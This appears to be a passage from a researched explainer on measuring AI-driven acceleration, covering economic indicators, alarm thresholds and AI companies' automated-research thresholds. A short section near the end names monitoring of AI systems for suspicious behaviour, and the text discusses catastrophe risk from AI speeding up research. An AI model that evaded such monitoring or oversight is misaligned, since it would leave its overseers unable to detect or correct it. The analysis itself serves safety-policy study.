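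*AI Paradox*, a Bank of Canada staff paper by Brault, Yang and Haghighi (2026), cites evidence of this pattern in US manufacturing. Kristina McElheran and colleagues studied tens of thousands of factories and firms and found that those adopting AI became less productive at first but gained in the longer run. The lag can be long for the whole economy. Electricity did not raise US manufacturing productivity growth until the 1920s, about 40 years after the first central power station opened. Investment in computers and communications took about a decade to show up in industry statistics. AI could spread faster because firms can get it over the internet and need less new equipment.

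Because of the J-curve, weak productivity growth would be expected early in an AI boom. It would also be expected if AI had no effect on the economy, so observing it barely helps to tell the two cases apart. Data on how much firms spend on training and reorganisation, or on how adopters fare over time, would distinguish them better.

### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

Experiments have found that AI produces large gains on individual tasks, but national statistics don't yet show a clear effect. Brault and colleagues report that AI assistants cut the time for writing, document preparation and programming by roughly 30 to 60 percent. Customer-support staff with an assistant resolved about 15 percent more issues per hour. Yet labour productivity in most advanced economies was growing by only about 1 percent a year, and they found little evidence of an AI effect in the aggregate figures.

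Both findings can be true. Suppose AI cuts the time some tasks take by 30 percent, and everyone works 40 hours a week and spends one of those hours using AI on such tasks. Without AI, that hour's work would take about 1 hour 26 minutes, so AI saves 26 minutes a week, enough to raise output per hour by about 1.1 percent. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.4 percentage points a year, about a quarter of the usual yearly fluctuation. Real gains could be smaller, since early adopters are often large, technically advanced firms, and some tasks are hard for AI to learn. When consultants used AI on a task beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

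AI mainly affects office and professional work, whose output is hard to measure, so official statistics could be understating productivity growth. Anyone who argues that productivity is already rising faster than the figures show needs evidence that the statistics are missing a growing share of output. Missing the same share every year would make measured output too low without changing its growth rate. To hide one percentage point of growth in a year, the missing share would have to rise by about one percentage point, for example from 3 to 4 percent of total output.

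Official statistics could not easily narrow the range of forecasts for AI's effect on productivity. One study cited by Brault and colleagues forecasts that AI will add between 0.15 and 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the G7 countries over the next decade. The upper figure is close to the change in productivity growth in the 1990s. The lower figure would be almost undetectable, because with yearly fluctuations of 1.5 points, even a 25-year average has a standard error of 0.3 points, twice the forecast gain.

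### Nordhaus's six tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a much larger change in a 2021 paper. He defined an economic singularity as the point after which advances in computing and AI make economic growth rise rapidly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists his six tests and explains why its own monitor, the Takeoff Tracker, uses only three of them:

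| Nordhaus's test | Use in Stanford's tracker |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Left out because estimates are hard to keep up to date and interpret |
| Productivity growth is rising | Included |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Included |
| The ratio of capital to output is rising, perhaps ever faster | Left out because its direction is unclear |
| Information capital, such as computers and software, is a rising share of all capital | Included |
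| Productivity growth outside the standard accounts is rising | Left out for now because regular estimates are hard to find |

The first test is whether capital's share of income rises as machines become cheaper relative to workers. If it does, owners can keep replacing workers with machines, and growth depends less and less on the supply of labour. The fourth test, which uses the ratio of capital to output, is ambiguous. The ratio may rise at first because companies build many data centres before these greatly increase output. Once automation is widespread, each unit of capital could produce more, and the ratio would fall.

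Nordhaus concluded in 2021 that "the economic singularity is not near". His tests detect a large economic change only once it is under way, so the economy would pass them well after any speed-up in AI capabilities.

### The Takeoff Tracker

Stanford's tracker follows 12 US series. It added output growth, interest rates, energy use and other measures to the three tests it took from Nordhaus. As of May 2026, it had found strong evidence in two series, mild evidence in three and none in the other seven, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026):

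| Series | Rating |
|---|---|
| Growth of total output | Neutral |
| Growth of labour productivity | Neutral |
| Growth of total factor productivity (output growth not explained by more labour or capital) | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Neutral |
| Growth of primary energy consumption | Neutral |
| Capital's share of spending on electronics, including its supply chain | Neutral |
| Highest such share in any sector | Neutral |
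| Growth of electricity generation | Mild |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild |
| Capital's share of national income | Strong |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong |

The supply-chain shares measure how close an industry is to producing without labour. Suppose a laptop sells for $100. The manufacturer pays $20 in wages, keeps $20 as a return on capital and buys $60 of parts. If the suppliers pay half of that $60 in wages and keep the other half, capital receives $50 in total, a share of 50 percent. A share of 100 percent would mean machines could make the product, its parts and everything used to make them without paid labour.

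To rate a series, Stanford's researchers fit a straight line to its values up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allow for errors that persist. (They first convert percentage shares to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit.) To account for uncertainty about the trend, they simulate many possible histories and refit the line to each. They then use each refitted model to simulate values after 2019, centred on the level the line gave for 2010. The latest one-year average counts as mild evidence of a takeoff if it is at or above the 80th percentile of these simulations, strong evidence if it is at or above the 95th, and evidence against a takeoff if it is at or below the 20th.

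Because the rule holds the trend at its 2010 level, a series can receive a strong rating without speeding up. A series that rises each year by a tenth of its typical error will be 1.7 typical errors above its 2010 level in 2027. That is past the 95th percentile if the trend is known exactly and the errors are normally distributed. Stanford chose the rule partly so that persistent trends would count as evidence. According to the tracker's notes, both series with strong ratings have only continued their earlier rise, so neither rating shows a change of pace.

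Some positive ratings would also occur by chance. Without any trend or takeoff, each series has a 20 percent chance of a mild or strong rating, so on average 2.4 of the 12 series would get one. In the tracker, five series have such a rating. Excluding the two that were already rising, three of the remaining ten have one, compared with two expected by chance. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab itself sees "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present".

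Neutral ratings for productivity don't rule out a smaller boom. If annual growth fluctuates by about as much as trend growth rose in the 1990s, a similar revival would push labour productivity growth past the 95th percentile in only about one year in four, and to at least a mild rating in slightly more than half of years. The tracker is better at detecting explosive growth than a return to 3 percent growth.

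### Young workers in exposed occupations

AI's effect on employment may be visible in particular groups of workers before it is visible in the economy as a whole. The clearest sign in the US so far comes from workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations with many tasks that AI could do, such as software development and customer service. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to show that employment in this group had fallen by 13 percent relative to work less exposed to AI.

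Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates the comparison monthly, using 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The updated sample gives these growth rates from then until April 2026:

| Workers | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 to 25 | −3.8% a year | 2.0% a year |
| All ages | 1.1% a year | 2.0% a year |

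Compounded over those 41 months, the yearly rates imply that employment of young workers fell about 12 percent in the most exposed occupations and rose about 7 percent in the least exposed. Employment in the most exposed group is therefore about 18 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the least exposed group. National totals would barely reflect this gap. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up 7.4 percent of the sample, and the most exposed occupations account for 38 percent of all jobs. If 38 percent of young workers also held these jobs, the gap would equal only about half a percent of total employment.

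Several findings point to AI as the cause. The gap remains after Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for interest rates and remote work, and after they exclude technology companies. Employment also fell more where people mostly use AI to do whole tasks than where they use it to help with their work. In another US study, junior employment declined sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't.

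Danish data support a different interpretation. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same differences between age groups there, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether employers encouraged AI use. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found a fall in the junior share of hires in exposed US jobs, but could explain it by how easily those jobs can be done remotely. A study by Lee Tucker suggests that some of the decline may have begun before ChatGPT was released. The Yale Budget Lab found little relation between AI exposure and total employment, although a problem confined to young workers might barely affect the total.

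The payroll sample includes only firms that used ADP throughout the five years, so it misses jobs at new firms and jobs lost when firms close. The least exposed fifth of occupations is a small comparison group, with only 6.4 percent of workers.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, this wouldn't show that AI was improving or spreading faster, because steady progress can produce a steady fall of 3.8 percent a year. Stanford reports that the pattern became stronger in the nine months after the first study. The decline may have sped up, or the gap may just have kept widening.

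### Interest rates before a boom

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them a higher return. Rapid growth should also make new capital more profitable, which increases demand for loans. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish formalised the first argument in 2025. The Takeoff Tracker includes the ten-year real interest rate (the return after inflation) for both reasons.

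The growth model used by Edge and colleagues gives a simple formula for the long-run real return:

R = G^γ / β

R is the amount received next year for one unit invested today, and G is consumption per person next year as a multiple of this year's. The weight that people give to next year's well-being compared with this year's is β, which Edge and colleagues set at 0.98. The remaining number, γ, measures how strongly people prefer even consumption over time. They set it at 1, but the effect is much larger with a value of 2:

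| Growth of consumption per person | Real return with γ = 1 | Real return with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% a year | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| 3.4% a year | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| 10% a year | 12.2% | 23.5% |

These are returns on capital, and safe government bonds usually pay less. Still, interest rates should be much higher if investors are convinced that 10 percent growth is coming than if they expect ordinary growth.

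Investors' uncertainty makes the signal much weaker. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that consumption growth will rise from 1.9 to 10 percent a year in five years' time. With γ = 1, this raises the ten-year real rate by about 0.3 percentage points. With a 50 percent chance, the rise would be 1.7 points. A rise of 0.3 points would be hard to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or a change in central-bank policy.

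Market prices also can't reveal a boom before investors recognise it. In the model of Edge and colleagues, if investors immediately recognise faster productivity growth, long-term interest rates rise but employment and investment fall sharply, the opposite of what happened in the 1990s. If investors learn as gradually as the forecasters did, employment and investment grow for several years while long-term rates rise only slowly.

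AI investors have information that had no equivalent in the 1990s, such as capability indices and AI companies' revenue, so their expectations could change before productivity does. In Stanford's mid-2026 assessment, real rates were elevated but not clearly outside their historical range, which is weak evidence against a coming boom. By design, a rate has about a 20 percent chance of reaching the tracker's mild or strong rating when nothing has changed. If that chance were 40 percent before a boom, a neutral rating would lower a 10 percent probability of a boom only to 7.7 percent.

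Share prices are even harder to interpret. Kahn and Rich added the stock market to their productivity model, but it was so volatile that the model's estimates became less stable, even with hindsight. The effect of faster growth on share prices is also unclear in theory, because faster growth raises future dividends but also raises interest rates, which reduces the value of those dividends today. If dividends grow at the same rate as consumption, the two effects cancel out when γ is 1, and the ratio of share prices to dividends doesn't change. When γ is 2, the ratio falls. A rise in the share prices of a few AI companies may mean only that investors expect those companies to earn more, possibly at the expense of others.

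## When should a signal count as an alarm?

The Takeoff Tracker's ratings and METR's slope ratio of 1.9 describe how strong the evidence for a change is. Whether a company or government should act on that evidence also depends on how harmful a false alarm would be compared with a missed or late detection. Someone who waits for proof avoids false alarms but will miss some real changes or notice them late.

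### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a company is considering a precaution against faster AI progress. Let p be the probability that the pace has changed. F is the cost of a false alarm, meaning a precaution taken when nothing has changed, and M is the cost of a miss, meaning the extra loss from doing nothing when the pace has changed. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. Acting is therefore better when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, or

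p > F / (F + M)

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the company should act once the probability of a change passes 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. At exactly that probability, nine out of ten alarms are false, but together they do no more harm than the one miss that the tenth alarm prevents. By the same formula, waiting until the probability reaches 95 percent makes sense only if a false alarm does 19 times as much harm as a miss.

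Expressed as odds, the threshold is F/M. An alarm justifies the precaution if its likelihood ratio is at least F/M divided by the prior odds. If the prior probability is 5 percent (odds of 1 to 19) and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio must be at least 19/9, or 2.1. The detection rule of Ho and colleagues has a false-alarm rate of 38 percent, so its ratio is about 2.4 if it catches 90 percent of doublings. Its alarm then raises the probability to 11 percent, just enough to justify the precaution. The required ratio would be 19 if the two mistakes were equally bad, and 5.4 if the prior were 2 percent and a miss were still nine times as bad.

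### Cheap and reversible steps

A single threshold can't suit every precaution, because F and M differ from one to the next. The costs in this table are invented:

| Step | Cost if the pace hasn't changed | Loss avoided if it has | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask outsiders to check the data | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Wait two weeks before using a new model for AI research | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Postpone a training run by six weeks | 60 | 140 | 30% |
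| Stop training for a year | 800 | 200 | 80% |

An observer who thinks a change is 15 percent likely should take only the first two steps. More steps become worthwhile as evidence accumulates.

The formula assumes that the company must act now or never. In practice, the company can also wait for more data, which favours steps it can cancel. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the pace has doubled, five more months of data will settle the question, and each month without a precaution costs 50 if the pace has doubled. Waiting costs an average of 0.2 × 250, or 50. An irreversible step would waste 100 if the pace has not doubled, an average of 0.8 × 100, or 80, so the company should wait. If a step costs 5 a month and the company can cancel it once the data show no change, it wastes an average of 0.8 × 25, or 20, so the company should take it at once.

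Anthropic's measures in late 2026 also varied in how burdensome they were. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable, with an exemption for safety work. It also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The article objects that outsiders can't verify the 14-day wait or the delay, because only Anthropic knows the original dates. If so, outsiders can't rely on these measures for protection, although the measures may still burden the company.

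### The Sahm rule

Economists have a simple public alarm for recessions. It goes off when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous twelve months. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed this rule in 2019 as a trigger for the US government to automatically send money to households.

In past data, the rule picks up all eight US recessions from 1970 to 2020, usually about three months after they began, with almost no false alarms. Official confirmation can take much longer. The committee that dates US recessions announced in December 2008 that one had started in December 2007.

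Unemployment was 4.0 percent in May 2024, 4.1 percent in June and 4.3 percent in July. Their average, 4.13 percent, was 0.53 points above the earlier low of 3.6 percent, so the Sahm rule signaled a recession when the July figure came out in August. No recession followed that year. Sahm had cautioned that unemployment was rising partly because immigration was adding workers faster than employers hired them, whereas in a typical recession it rises mainly because of layoffs.

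The rule is still useful despite the false alarm. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, even eight correct signals out of eight would give the next one only a 90 percent chance of being right. Adding the false alarm lowers this to 82 percent, which is still well above the threshold for payments to households, unless a false alarm does more than four times as much harm as a miss.

The Sahm rule is useful because anyone can calculate it from one published series and its threshold was public before the data arrived. However, it compares unemployment with a recent low, so it misses slow increases. If unemployment rose steadily by 0.4 points a year, the rule would never give a signal. This is a minor problem for recessions, in which unemployment rises quickly, but a serious one for AI progress, which could speed up gradually.

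### The companies' thresholds

Three leading AI companies include faster AI progress among the dangers that call for stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues compared the versions that were current in July 2026:

| Company and version | Required speed-up | Duration | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Double | A year, in Anthropic's explanation | The pace expected without significant AI contributions to research |
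| OpenAI, April 2025 | Five times | "Several months" | Progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially accelerating" | Not stated | Historical rates |

Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, which is together equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. At double the pace, the increase would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic's condition also requires that AI could plausibly be responsible for much of the doubling.

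OpenAI's threshold requires AI to produce a full generation of model improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks. Google DeepMind gives no number for its threshold, so two people could agree on all the data and still disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

Anthropic later changed the wording of its threshold for automated AI research. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the update among the policy changes since the previous report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that by November the company also compared its pace with the fastest extended progress it had seen without significant help from AI. This comparison guards against a baseline that happens to be slow, a weakness METR also saw in its own estimate.

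A single model would also meet Anthropic's threshold, even without a doubling, if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

### A common threshold

A fivefold speed-up for three months adds (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months of progress beyond the old trend, and a doubling for a year adds (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds as equivalent, provided that "several months" means three and the two baselines are the same. They base their proposed minimum threshold for all companies on OpenAI's because it requires the more extreme acceleration and is compatible with Google DeepMind's wording.

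Their measure is the ECI. They compare a company's new model, n, with an earlier one, n − k, that was also the company's best at release:

r = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋ₖ) / (tₙ − tₙ₋ₖ)

C is a model's score and t is its release date. The company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times its baseline rate, r₀, and the two models came out at least three months apart. If a company releases models more often than that, the calculation uses the most recent model that is at least three months older than the new one.

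The baseline rate has to come from a fixed period. If the baseline kept moving, a company could accelerate every year without breaking its trend. For example, if its pace rises by 50 percent a year, it is always 1.5 times the previous year's pace, even though after four years it is more than 5 times the first year's.

The three-month minimum also limits false alarms. If each score has an independent error of 2 points and the baseline is 16 points a year, a rate measured over three months has a standard error of about 11 points a year, or 0.7 times the baseline. A company whose pace had not changed would appear to have doubled it in about 8 percent of checks, but would almost never appear to be going five times as fast.

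This protection means missing many accelerations. A company whose pace was exactly five times the baseline would fall short of a ratio of 5 in about half of all checks. A company that kept up four times the baseline for a year would gain three extra years of progress, three times as much as Anthropic's threshold requires, without reaching that ratio. The two thresholds are equivalent only for the speeds and durations used in the calculation.

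### The result for Claude Mythos

Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores that they read from charts in Anthropic's system card. (These are on Anthropic's own index, the AECI.) Mythos scored 161. Claude Opus 4.6, with 152, had come out only 61 days earlier, so they went back to Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 and came out 134 days before Mythos. For the baseline, they used the 16-point gain from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet over 357 days in 2024 and early 2025:

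| Earlier model | Gain | Days | Points a year | Ratio to baseline of 16.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |

Both ratios are below 5, and the higher one wouldn't have counted anyway because the models were less than three months apart. With an error of 2 points in each of the four scores, the 95 percent range for the ratio of 2.66 is roughly 1.4 to 4.0. Mythos alone therefore couldn't show whether the pace had doubled, but a fivefold increase was very unlikely.

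The choice of baseline matters as much as these errors. Anterola and colleagues would accept either 2024, the year in OpenAI's wording, or 2018–2024, which Anthropic used in earlier versions of its policy. On the public ECI, progress was a little more than half as fast before April 2024 as afterwards. If Anthropic's models had followed the same pattern, a baseline from before that date would raise the ratio from 2.66 to about 4.9. But nostalgebraist found no such speed-up in Anthropic's scores in 2024, so the effect may be much smaller.

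The ratio also depends on release dates, which companies control. If Anthropic had released Mythos 60 days later, the ratio would have been 1.8 instead of 2.66. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model became available inside the company, and suggest that outside auditors may need access to it. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February. Dating Mythos to the end of February would raise the ratio to about 3.7, but only if Opus 4.5 had no similar delay.

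Even with accurate dates, the threshold reflects an earlier pace of research, because a model's improvement over its predecessor comes from work done before the new model could help. By the time the measured pace reaches five times the baseline, the current pace may be higher still. Anterola and colleagues regard this delay as a reason for companies to accept the threshold, since nobody could call it premature, but for a government that needs early warning, it is a reason to set the threshold well below five.

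The formula also doesn't show what caused a speed-up. The researchers suggest checking whether scores on AI research tasks have risen unusually fast and whether the company has used more compute. They add that faster progress may justify precautions whatever its cause, because every danger that grows with AI capability would arrive sooner.

### METR's review in May

A company that decides not to raise an alarm needs evidence for that decision too. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field. METR reviewed this argument in May and agreed with the conclusion but not the reasoning. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, such as its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports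 that the model had automated an important field.

METR's most important objection for early detection was that the argument overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate AI research while people still did an essential part of the work. Showing that a model can't replace researchers therefore doesn't show that the pace of research is unchanged.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", which treats a lack of data as evidence against a change. It recommended better surveys and other evidence that would give earlier warning of AI progress. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, updated to anticipate those changes, still found the evidence inadequate.

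### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's August report used leading indicators, which put the speed-up below the threshold. METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of the models causing a catastrophe was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

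METR's November findings reopened the question. From her reading of them and of Anthropic's policy, Cotra thought that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold, as thezvi reports. Zinner traces how Anthropic's own position changed in its filings for a stock-market listing:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
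- On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The day before the last filing, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card covers only that model, whereas Anthropic's condition also applies when the company expects a doubling, and the filing covers the expected pace of its research.

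Part of the disagreement over what had already happened comes from the choice of baseline. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its own past and found that it had about doubled. Anthropic's policy also calls for a comparison with the pace expected without significant help from AI. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, so without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one, and the doubled pace is only about 1.7 times that. If AI's share stayed at 80 percent, Anthropic would have to improve its models about 2.7 times as fast as before for this ratio to reach 2. That is within the range of 1.3 to 3 that METR said wouldn't surprise it, but well above its central estimate.

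The exact ratio matters less under a rule that weighs the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm. If half the probability lies above 1.9, METR's 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the AECI implies roughly a 40 percent chance that the true ratio to the past trend was above 2. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a 10 percent chance is enough to justify acting, so it makes little difference whether the best estimate is 1.9, 1.97 or 2.1. The exact estimate matters much more for a costly step such as stopping training for a year.

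Most of the measures that Anthropic connects with its threshold are relatively cheap. They include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, researching better security, and systematically testing whether models behave as intended. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that Anthropic plans to have tightened security and monitoring by the time it reaches the threshold. Waiting until benchmark scores showed a doubling would leave no time to prepare, which is a good reason to let the expectation of one count as an alarm.

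An expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Infobae reports that METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but that it wasn't confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models. It also hasn't stated which models it had in mind on 10 November, how large a speed-up it expects from them, or when, so outsiders won't be able to tell later whether the forecast was right.
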